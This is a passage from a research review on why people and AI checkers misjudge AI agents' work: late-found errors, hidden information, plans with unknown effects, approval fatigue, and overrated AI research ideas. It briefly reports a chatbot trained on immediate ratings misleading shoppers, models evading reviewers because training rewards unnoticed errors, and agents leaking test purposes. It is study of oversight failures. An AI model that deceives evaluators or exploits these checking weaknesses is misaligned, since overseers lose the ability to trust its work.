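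The extra checks reduced total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Checking early saves time because the agent has fewer steps to redo and the person has fewer to search. In the 16-step game, the researchers assumed that the agent got each step right 93% of the time, so an error-free run had only a 31% chance. With a check every four steps, each stretch would have a 75% chance of being error-free, and a person who found a problem would need to search only four steps.

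This comes close to varying dependence at a fixed length, since moving the error changed how many steps came after it. But the researchers measured time, not whether people approved wrong work. For their model, they also assumed that every state after an error is wrong and that a person who checks a state can tell whether it is wrong.

The model would be less useful for the exchange-rate example. An evaluator who checked step 8 would see correct calculations based on the wrong rate and might approve them. Under the model, all earlier steps would then count as correct, and later searches for errors would start from step 9. Frequent checks could therefore make a silent error harder to find.

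In a pilot study with eight people, some participants knew the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake. This happened in three trials of the cooking game. The agent had kept acting after the mistake, and the participants had expected it to correct itself later.

None of these experiments varied dependence alone. A direct test could use pairs of 20-step traces with the same mistake at step 4. In one version, the agent would reuse the faulty result, and in the other, it would return to the original source at each later step. Evaluators would also judge versions without the mistake, so that researchers could measure both missed mistakes and false alarms. A third version, in which the mistake caused visible problems later, would show whether dependence helps evaluators when it exposes an error.

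### How developers supervise agents

Developers who use agents at work seldom follow every step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run in real time, and those who did mostly glanced at the logs.

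They put much of their effort into planning. They divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, which shortens the chain and limits how far an error can spread. This may be one reason they saw little need for monitoring. The findings may not apply to agents that work on one large job for hours.

The developers often took shortcuts in their reviews. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, much as participants in the web-agent studies trusted a reasonable process. Others skimmed the output or relied on passing tests, even though tests can miss defects. Some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

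Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This can catch an error that only one agent makes, but not one that occurs because both misread the request in the same way.

Correcting an agent also created more work. When developers asked for a fix, they felt they had to review all of the code again because the agent might have changed other parts. One developer found that an agent didn't recover after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This fits the failed runs in which agents changed their plans but kept their false beliefs.

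More frequent approvals could help developers catch errors sooner, but they can also lead to what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. The sessions in the experiment with extra checks lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how people would respond after weeks of such requests.

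In the interviews, developers described how they work, but the interviews did not measure how many errors they miss. The shortcuts may be sensible for a prototype but dangerous for a payment system.

### When evaluators of agents disagree

Automatic checks could reduce how much people have to read, but they can also miss errors in a sequence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested several such checks on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The agent could change a database, for example by cancelling a reservation. Whether a change was allowed depended on a written policy and on facts from earlier in the conversation, such as whether the customer had proved their identity.

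The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. An AI evaluator reads the transcript, with or without the policy. A much simpler boundary check tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdicts. The error rates in the table are for whether the agent handled the request correctly. They are converted from Im's figures, which are weighted so that the 120 conversations represent the full set.

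| Automatic check | False positive rate | False negative rate | Forbidden changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |
| Boundary check | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 3% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 88% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |

GPT-4.1 mini, the AI evaluator, approved nearly everything. In one case, it passed a conversation that ended politely but in which the agent had cancelled a reservation against policy. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, so asking it again would not have helped. Giving it the full transcript instead of a shortened one also made little difference.

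GPT-5.6 Sol was better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Giving it the policy mainly made it stricter. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had judged fully correct.

The boundary check caught all the forbidden changes because it tested for that kind of error. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of those, the task required a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

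Native scoring caught 40 of the 53, but it can miss a violation along the way when the final database is correct. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8–17% of the actions that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

Dependence can also lead a checker to reject good work. In some conditions, Im had another model check each change before the agent made it. In one conversation, the customer proved their identity near the start, but the checker received only the eight most recent messages. It repeatedly rejected the customer's legitimate cancellation and return, citing a lack of proof of identity. This error also involved partial observability, because the final request depended on an earlier step that the checker could not see.

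The human annotators also found policy compliance hard to judge. They initially agreed on 65% of the conversations. They then narrowed the question to whether the final state complied with the policy, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected, and judged again independently. Agreement rose to 74%, but about 63% would be expected by chance, given how often each annotator answered "compliant". No automatic check did significantly better on this question than a rule that called every conversation compliant.

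The annotators disagreed on about 26% of the conversations. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the annotators' average error rate was at least 13%, whatever the correct answers were.

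## Unknown dynamics: judging plans before their results

An evaluator who checks an agent's plan has to predict what the plan will do, rather than look for an error that has already happened, as they would in finished work. They may read every step and still not know whether the steps will work, like the Lisbon traveller who did not know the airline's rule about skipped flights.

Unknown dynamics are different from chance. Suppose a lever always opens the same one of two doors, but the evaluator doesn't know which. A single pull would show them. With a fair coin, the evaluator already knows the odds, and no number of tosses will help them predict the next one. Until someone pulls the lever, asking the evaluator to think again won't help, and neither will asking ten other people who have never seen it work, because none of them knows which door it opens.

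Most of the evidence comes from research proposals. Evaluators can score a proposal, and other people can then carry it out to see whether it works.

### Carrying out 43 research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 79 language-technology researchers to review ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote some, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. A model put all the proposals into the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI-written ones by their prose. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and about as likely to be effective.

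The same team then had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas, assigned at random from their preferred topics (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

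| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness before anyone carried them out, and 4.13 for effectiveness afterward. On the scale for finished projects, a 6 means a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some settings, while 4.13 falls between "mostly ineffective" and "mixed results". Scores for the human ideas barely changed.

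Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas also had higher final scores on all four, but none of those differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

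The early scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do well within each group. The correlation between expected and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Chance also limited these correlations, because each final score depended on one person's attempt at the project and the opinions of four or five reviewers.

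### Why the AI ideas fell further

Reviewers applied more criteria to the finished projects than to the proposals. When commenting on the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Their comments on the finished papers covered the results, the choice of comparison methods, the quality of the experiments and the cost. These additional criteria probably explain why the overall score for human ideas fell by 0.63 points while their other scores hardly changed.

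Wider criteria would explain the larger drop for AI ideas only if the AI projects had more of the weaknesses that reviewers were now looking for. This is plausible, since AI projects averaged 4.73 for technical soundness, compared with 5.38 for human projects. A careful reader could have spotted some of these weaknesses in the proposals, such as a method that needed a lot of computing, so not all of the drop came from unknown dynamics. The effectiveness score is less open to this objection because it measures only how well the method performed against established alternatives.

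The change of reviewers is a weaker explanation. A stricter second panel would have lowered the scores of both groups, but the effectiveness scores of human ideas hardly changed.

High scores also tend to fall when measured again, because they are partly due to lucky errors. In Si and colleagues' first study, AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and human ideas 5.1. The AI ideas that people later carried out had averaged higher than the rest of their group (6.00), and the human ones lower (4.83). If these differences came entirely from rating errors, we should measure the drops from the averages for all the ideas, which gives about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ideas. The difference between the drops would then be about 1.1 points, roughly the study's margin of error, instead of 1.83. Lucky first scores could therefore explain around 40% of the difference.

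How the team chose the AI ideas may explain some of the rest. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. A model then ranked them, and reviewers saw the top-ranked ideas, except in one condition where a team member made the selection. The team had chosen the ranking model because it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones, so it probably favoured ideas that appealed to reviewers. Human experts submitted one idea each, and on average placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

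The AI ideas had gone through much more selection than the human ones, which is the same kind of adversarial pressure as picking the best-rated of 16 drafts. The study therefore can't separate the effect of this pressure from that of unknown dynamics.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas seem less important. In six AI projects, researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, but excluding these projects made almost no difference. People spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours versus 113), yet reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and similar scores for following the original idea.

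A cleaner experiment would use a single panel, with half of the reviewers chosen at random to see the results.

### Picking the idea that works better

Reviewers' scores are still opinions, even when the reviewers have seen the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective standard in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed experts two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The right answer was the idea that had scored better on more of the benchmarks in a published paper.

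The 25 experts judged 45 pairs of ideas in areas they knew, with five people assigned to each pair and about nine minutes spent on each judgment. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than tossing a coin, but with so few pairs its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Using only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but this figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues identified those experts from the same 45 pairs.

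The experts seem to have lacked knowledge rather than shared a false belief. On average, each one agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more than the 69% expected if five people guessed by tossing coins. They did share some habits, and complex mathematics often misled them into choosing the idea that performed worse.

The results were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it consult older papers. It was then right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 51% before the training. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. Past results therefore contained useful information about what would work, and the experts either didn't have it or didn't use it.

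This training comes close to manipulating knowledge of dynamics directly, since the same model judged the same pairs before and after learning how thousands of similar comparisons had turned out. But a person might learn less than the model did from the same examples. The comparison with experts is also less decisive than it looks, because the trained model judged only seven more pairs correctly than they did. The pairs in that comparison were probably harder than average, since the model also did worse on them.

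The 51% is about twice what random guessing would score. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other studies in which models picked the better of two options more often than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses results from public leaderboards to train much smaller models for the same task.

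### Knowing when a prediction is possible

Experts may know when they can't predict a result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to predict the results of recent physics, chemistry and biology experiments from descriptions of them. The questions were multiple choice or asked for a number or a written answer. The specialists were right about 20% of the time.

They also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so they must have considered relatively few of the results predictable.

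The programmers who judged AI-written assertions, by contrast, were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. If evaluators of plans are more like the specialists, it would help to let them ask for a trial instead of approving or rejecting a plan. They could then approve or reject only the plans whose effects they understand. The AI models in the study couldn't be trusted with that choice, because their accuracy stayed near 20% however feasible they thought a prediction was.

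Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models relevant background facts that experts had collected, mostly from earlier studies, but this raised accuracy by only about three percentage points on average. When an evaluator has seen only part of a finished piece of work, one missing fact can be enough to judge it, but these models usually could not predict the result even with a description of the experiment and many of the relevant facts.

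### Ratings before and after the outcome

If evaluators misjudge plans before seeing the results, developers could collect their feedback afterward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop in a simulated online store. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but the store hid the relevant features, so they had to ask the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

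Half of the participants used a chatbot trained with ordinary feedback, given right after the conversation. The other half used one trained with feedback given after a simulated outcome. A larger model gave the feedback for both chatbots in place of people.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
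| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one led to much worse decisions. That chatbot's early ratings had no detectable correlation with the value of the decision. Waiting for the outcome therefore made people's ratings much more informative.

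However, the shoppers' problem was partial observability, combined with a chatbot trained to please. They knew what it would mean to own a television without 8K resolution, but they didn't know whether the one they were considering had 8K. An honest product description would have helped them as much as waiting did. The study is good evidence for delaying feedback, but weak evidence about plans whose effects nobody knows.

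The same distinction limits the use of simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that even a somewhat inaccurate simulation can discourage deception, because the chatbot's sales talk doesn't affect the simulated outcome. This could work well for product features. But a model that lacks the information to predict whether a research method will work can't simulate the result reliably, and an evaluator who relied on the simulation would lack that information too.

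### Choosing between safety proposals

For some plans, nobody has obtained any results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs all written by Claude Opus 4.6. They estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time, while the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time.

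Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test's correct answers came from researchers' judgments. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their scores with a partner and then revised them. A pair of proposals could enter the test only if one researcher had strong confidence in their judgments and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. One person supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

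Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy by comparing these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Most pairs combined proposals on different questions, so the two scores in a pair often came from different people. The 77% is how often the answers agreed with the scores on the 85 pairs where the two scores differed.

The 77% agreement rate is also for unusually clear cases. When the researchers scored proposals on the same question before any discussion, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after a discussion, and higher still where the scores were far apart. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 48.9% that Wen and colleagues measured against experimental results. It also measures only agreement, and safety researchers who agree can still be wrong about which project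 would succeed.

An informal trial shows how far judgments of the same proposal can differ. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with AI and entered what they considered the best two in a real selection round alongside human-written ones. The selectors, who did not know that a model had written the two, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

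| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Misreading or confusing text | 23% |
| Not knowing about earlier work | 9% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the first of these causes is clearly a matter of unknown dynamics. The second concerns what makes a proposal good, and two people could disagree about that even if they expected the same results.

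### What waiting for results can repair

Judging a plan before its results does little harm if the evaluator knows how the plan will work out. The specialists in *SciPredict* made every prediction before seeing a result, yet their accuracy ranged from 5% to 80%. Judging early can't explain that range because they did it every time, though the questions also differed in other ways. Delayed results matter mainly because evaluators who lack the relevant knowledge can't get it in time.

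Evaluators can misjudge plans even when they share a standard. Wen and colleagues told their experts which benchmarks would decide the winner, and the experts still did no better than chance. Missing causal knowledge therefore seems enough to make expert judgments nearly useless, at least for difficult comparisons between published ideas. No study reviewed here gave human evaluators that knowledge and measured how much their error rates fell.

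Results can supply the missing knowledge, but they settle only some disagreements. An experiment can show which of two researchers was right about whether a technique will generalise, but not how much novelty should count, which is a problem for any task without an agreed criterion. A short conversation can correct a misreading without an experiment.

Reviewers seem to agree more when they can see results. In the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers of untested ideas agreed about which were among the best and worst 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure was 66.0% and 71.9% for finished papers at two machine learning conferences. The papers and reviewers also differed, so results may not account for the whole increase, and reviewers of finished papers still often disagreed.

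Waiting for results can take a lot of work. Carrying out the 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of skilled labor, and a single attempt can fail through bad luck or poor execution even if the idea is good. Waiting makes more sense when trials are quick. Anthropic describes AI agents that look for ways to correct specific failures in a small model, such as deception, by training it for about 30 minutes at a time. A benchmark then measures whether the fix worked, so no one has to predict it. But keeping the highest-scoring of many fixes can also favor those that score well because of errors in the benchmark.

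Other plans must be judged before their results are known, because the effects are irreversible or would come too late. Baig and colleagues point out that safety research often depends on forecasts about future AI systems, with no ground truth to check them against. A trial can show whether a monitoring method catches deceptive behaviour in today's models, but evaluators can only predict whether it would also do so in a more capable model.

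## Rival predictors: difficulty, evaluator knowledge, trust and unclear criteria

The experts who couldn't pick the better of two research ideas may have failed because they didn't know what the methods would do, or because the comparisons were hard. Simpler explanations for evaluator error include difficulty, what the evaluator knows, how much they trust the AI system, and whether anyone has settled what counts as good work. If these factors predict mistaken verdicts as well as the five properties do, the properties add nothing to the prediction.

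### Hard to solve, easy to check

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, gave language models sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing jobs. They scored each question's difficulty as the percentage of people they expected to fail it. A sum's score depended on how many digits had to be carried, and an anagram's on its length. Online participants, mostly non-experts, then judged whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure.

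The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers. They often accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognized as hard. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, participants typically judged 10% to 40% of wrong answers to be right. Zhou and colleagues found few areas where people accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe, mainly easy sums and a wider range of anagrams.

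Difficulty can mislead as a predictor of misjudgment, because a question that is hard to solve may be easy or hard to check. Unscrambling the letters "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty score of 97, but anyone can check the answer "acknowledgements" by crossing off letters. Adding two numbers of 20 or more digits scores 99, and the obvious way to check the answer is to do the sum again.

Harder questions also lead to more wrong approvals because more of the answers are wrong, even if the evaluator's false positive rate stays the same.

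For AI evaluators, difficulty seems mainly to increase wrongful rejections. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four groups by difficulty and found that evaluators rejected more right answers to harder problems but were not consistently worse at catching wrong ones. They often solved the problem themselves to compare answers, and their own answers were more often wrong on harder problems. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved an error in the evaluator's own answer. People who check work by redoing it could reject right answers for the same reason.

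Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, but some newer surveys suggest people still find difficult answers hard to check. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 68.2% of participants said they could verify AI answers to difficult problems, fewer than for simple ones. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of respondents who believed all the AI's answers to difficult problems were correct rose from 15.8% to 36.4% over three waves, though each wave had only about 20 to 30 respondents. Neither survey result shows how often people were wrong, and the growing trust could be justified if the models had improved.

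### Knowing the answer already

An evaluator may catch a mistake because they already know the answer. This could partly explain why Bowman and colleagues' participants, who chatted with an unreliable assistant, did better than either the assistant or people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about a long text, the number of messages made no detectable difference.

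Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the assistant is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will be right on

30% + 70% × 75% = 82.5%

of the questions. The person improves on the assistant without assessing any of its arguments. But if the assistant already knows everything the person knows, the pair will be right only 75% of the time. This kind of advantage should therefore shrink as models learn more.

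The reanalysis is only weak evidence for this strategy, because it relies on a correlation. Participants may have sent more messages about the questions they found harder, which they were also more likely to get wrong.

Other evidence on knowledge is mixed. Better Python programmers found more silent defects, but programming experience did not predict how well people judged assertions. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and even more weakly with skill at logical deduction (0.15). In another experiment, neither medical nor legal experience predicted performance. But few participants had such experience, and the analysis assumed that it would help equally on every topic, so it could not show whether people with medical experience did better on questions about surgery.

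### Trusting a system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments around questions that participants were unlikely to know how to answer. In the first experiment, 192 people each received four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned a GPT model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each person, the researchers chose three questions that the model had already answered correctly and one that it had got wrong.

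Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers. They correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. If we treat the model's original answer as the output under review, their false positive rate was about 62%, and their overall accuracy implies a false negative rate of about 18%. This gives a sensitivity of about 0.6, close to that of the programmers who judged assertions.

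Even this result may overstate how well participants caught mistakes. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no mistake to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the 69% of the other participants. But they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. This fits the debate experiments, in which much of the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

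Some deference to the model was reasonable. Suppose a person's own guess is right 55% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a two-choice question, the model is right with probability

(0.75 × 0.45) / (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 71%.

The person should usually accept the model's answer unless they find evidence against it. In signal detection terms, this kind of trust shifts the criterion, so the person accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. It becomes harmful when it also affects how they look for evidence or interpret it.

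Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six suggested lines of research from GPT-4. The suggestions did not help, as freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

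After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, since participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including claims that did not settle the question. For example, one question offered two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both began with the same words for "at the funeral", so checking those words could not help participants choose between them.

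Another possible explanation is that web pages tend to mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Participants could then have become more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to do the same research without an AI answer.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who worked without AI, but did not assign them randomly. These ten averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%, and most people who saw those answers scored fairly close to that. Seeing the same AI answer may make evaluators' mistakes more alike, which would make a panel less useful.

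### Which partner is better, and at what

Whether people should defer to an AI system depends on which of them is more accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the results, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

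The type of task also mattered, as human-AI combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but to gain when creating content. Tasks of the same type can still differ in the five properties. Approving a small function and choosing between two forecasts are both decisions, but chance plays a large part only in the second. The meta-analysis measured joint performance, so it does not show which kind of mistake the evaluators made.

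*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same set of studies and finds that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, but they are consistent with the improvement in *Looks Fine to Me* after programmers saw their results.

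### Rating tasks for messiness

METR's work on AI agents shows one way to test many task features at once. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had three people mark which of 16 "messiness" factors were present in software and machine learning tasks. A task's score was the number of factors present. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, but they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

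They then compared the scores with agents' success rates. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, and each extra point of messiness was associated with a drop of roughly 8.1% in the average success rate. Several of the factors resemble the five properties or their rivals.

| Messiness factor | Meaning | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking required | The agent has to find out things it could not know in advance | Partial observability |
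| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | Other agents or programs take advantage of its weaknesses | Adversarial pressure |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect | Stochasticity, unknown dynamics |
| Irreversible mistakes | An early mistake can permanently lower the score | Sequential dependence |
| Dynamic environment | Things change even if the agent does nothing | None of the five |
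| Non-explicit scoring | The agent doesn't know exactly what will earn a good score | Unclear criteria |

These ratings predict AI failure, not evaluator error, and the two can differ a lot. For example, an agent may struggle against an opponent that exploits its mistakes, but an evaluator can easily see who won. Studying evaluator error would require rating each task from the evaluator's point of view.

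It should also avoid two weaknesses of the messiness scores. Kwa and colleagues chose factors partly because they expected them to be hard for AI agents, so the scores may fit the models of that time better than earlier or later ones. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, which makes the effects of messiness and length harder to separate.

One small experiment shows the danger of assuming that a feature of a task causes failure. Kwa and colleagues took a task that required finding a fact in a set of documents and made it messier by replacing the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removing the relevant report's name from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without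 the name, it searched more widely. With only about a hundred runs in total, some of the improvement could be due to chance.

### When experts disagree about what is good

Sometimes evaluators disagree because nobody has settled what good work is. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem. They call other tasks "fuzzy", such as deciding what a research paper implies.

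A fuzzy task may still be easy to judge. It is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't use that category to predict evaluator error, because the error is part of its definition. Disagreement among experts is a more useful predictor, since researchers can measure it before anyone evaluates the AI's work.

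Disagreement is different from error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely but wrongly accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Conversely, two people who disagree about how much novelty should count in a research proposal may both be reasonable, and scoring one as mistaken would mean choosing the other's standard as the ground truth. A high error rate on such a task may therefore reflect the choice of standard more than the evaluators' judgment.

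Bowkis and colleagues' main example is judging whether a new AI system is safe. A reviewer has to combine many results that may share the same weakness. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. A reviewer who understands each test perfectly could still underestimate the chance that both miss the flaw by a factor of ten if they wrongly assume the failures are independent.

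Bowkis and colleagues argue that such mistakes will be harder to catch in AI-generated research, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Training then adds adversarial pressure to a task that already has unclear criteria. They add that AI agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They support these claims with arguments and examples but don't measure how often reviewers err.

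### Wei's list and the five properties

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei lists what makes a task verifiable, starting with agreement about what is good. Wei wants to predict which tasks developers can easily train AI to do, but the properties on the list could also serve as rival predictors of evaluator error.

| Wei's property | Meaning | Relation to the five properties |
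|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Missing from the five |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes seconds | Missing, though several of the five can slow checking down |
| Scalable to verify | It is possible to check many solutions at once | Missing |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks quality | Partial observability and stochasticity can both add noise |
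| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better | Missing |

Speed and noise describe how a check performs, while the five properties may explain why it is slow or noisy. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test. The test is slow because nobody knows in advance what the diet will do to people, a case of unknown dynamics. Someone who knew only that the test was slow could not tell whether more staff, better records or a longer trial would help.

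Wei's list leaves out sequential dependence and adversarial pressure. Leaving out adversarial pressure matters because Wei's law predicts that AI will come to solve the tasks that are easy to check, but training a model against a check can make the check less reliable.

The five properties don't cover time, agreed criteria or preparation. A lack of time or agreed criteria could cause an error even on a task with none of the five. On preparation, Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of tests can make checking much faster. The same task can therefore be easy for one evaluator and hard for another, depending on the tools they have.

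### A regression that could decide

Researchers could test the five properties against these rivals by collecting verdicts on many tasks from several domains and fitting a regression. To capture both kinds of error, the model should predict approval and include whether the output was right:

z(probability of approval) = a + b × R + sum of (c × X) + sum of (d × X × R)

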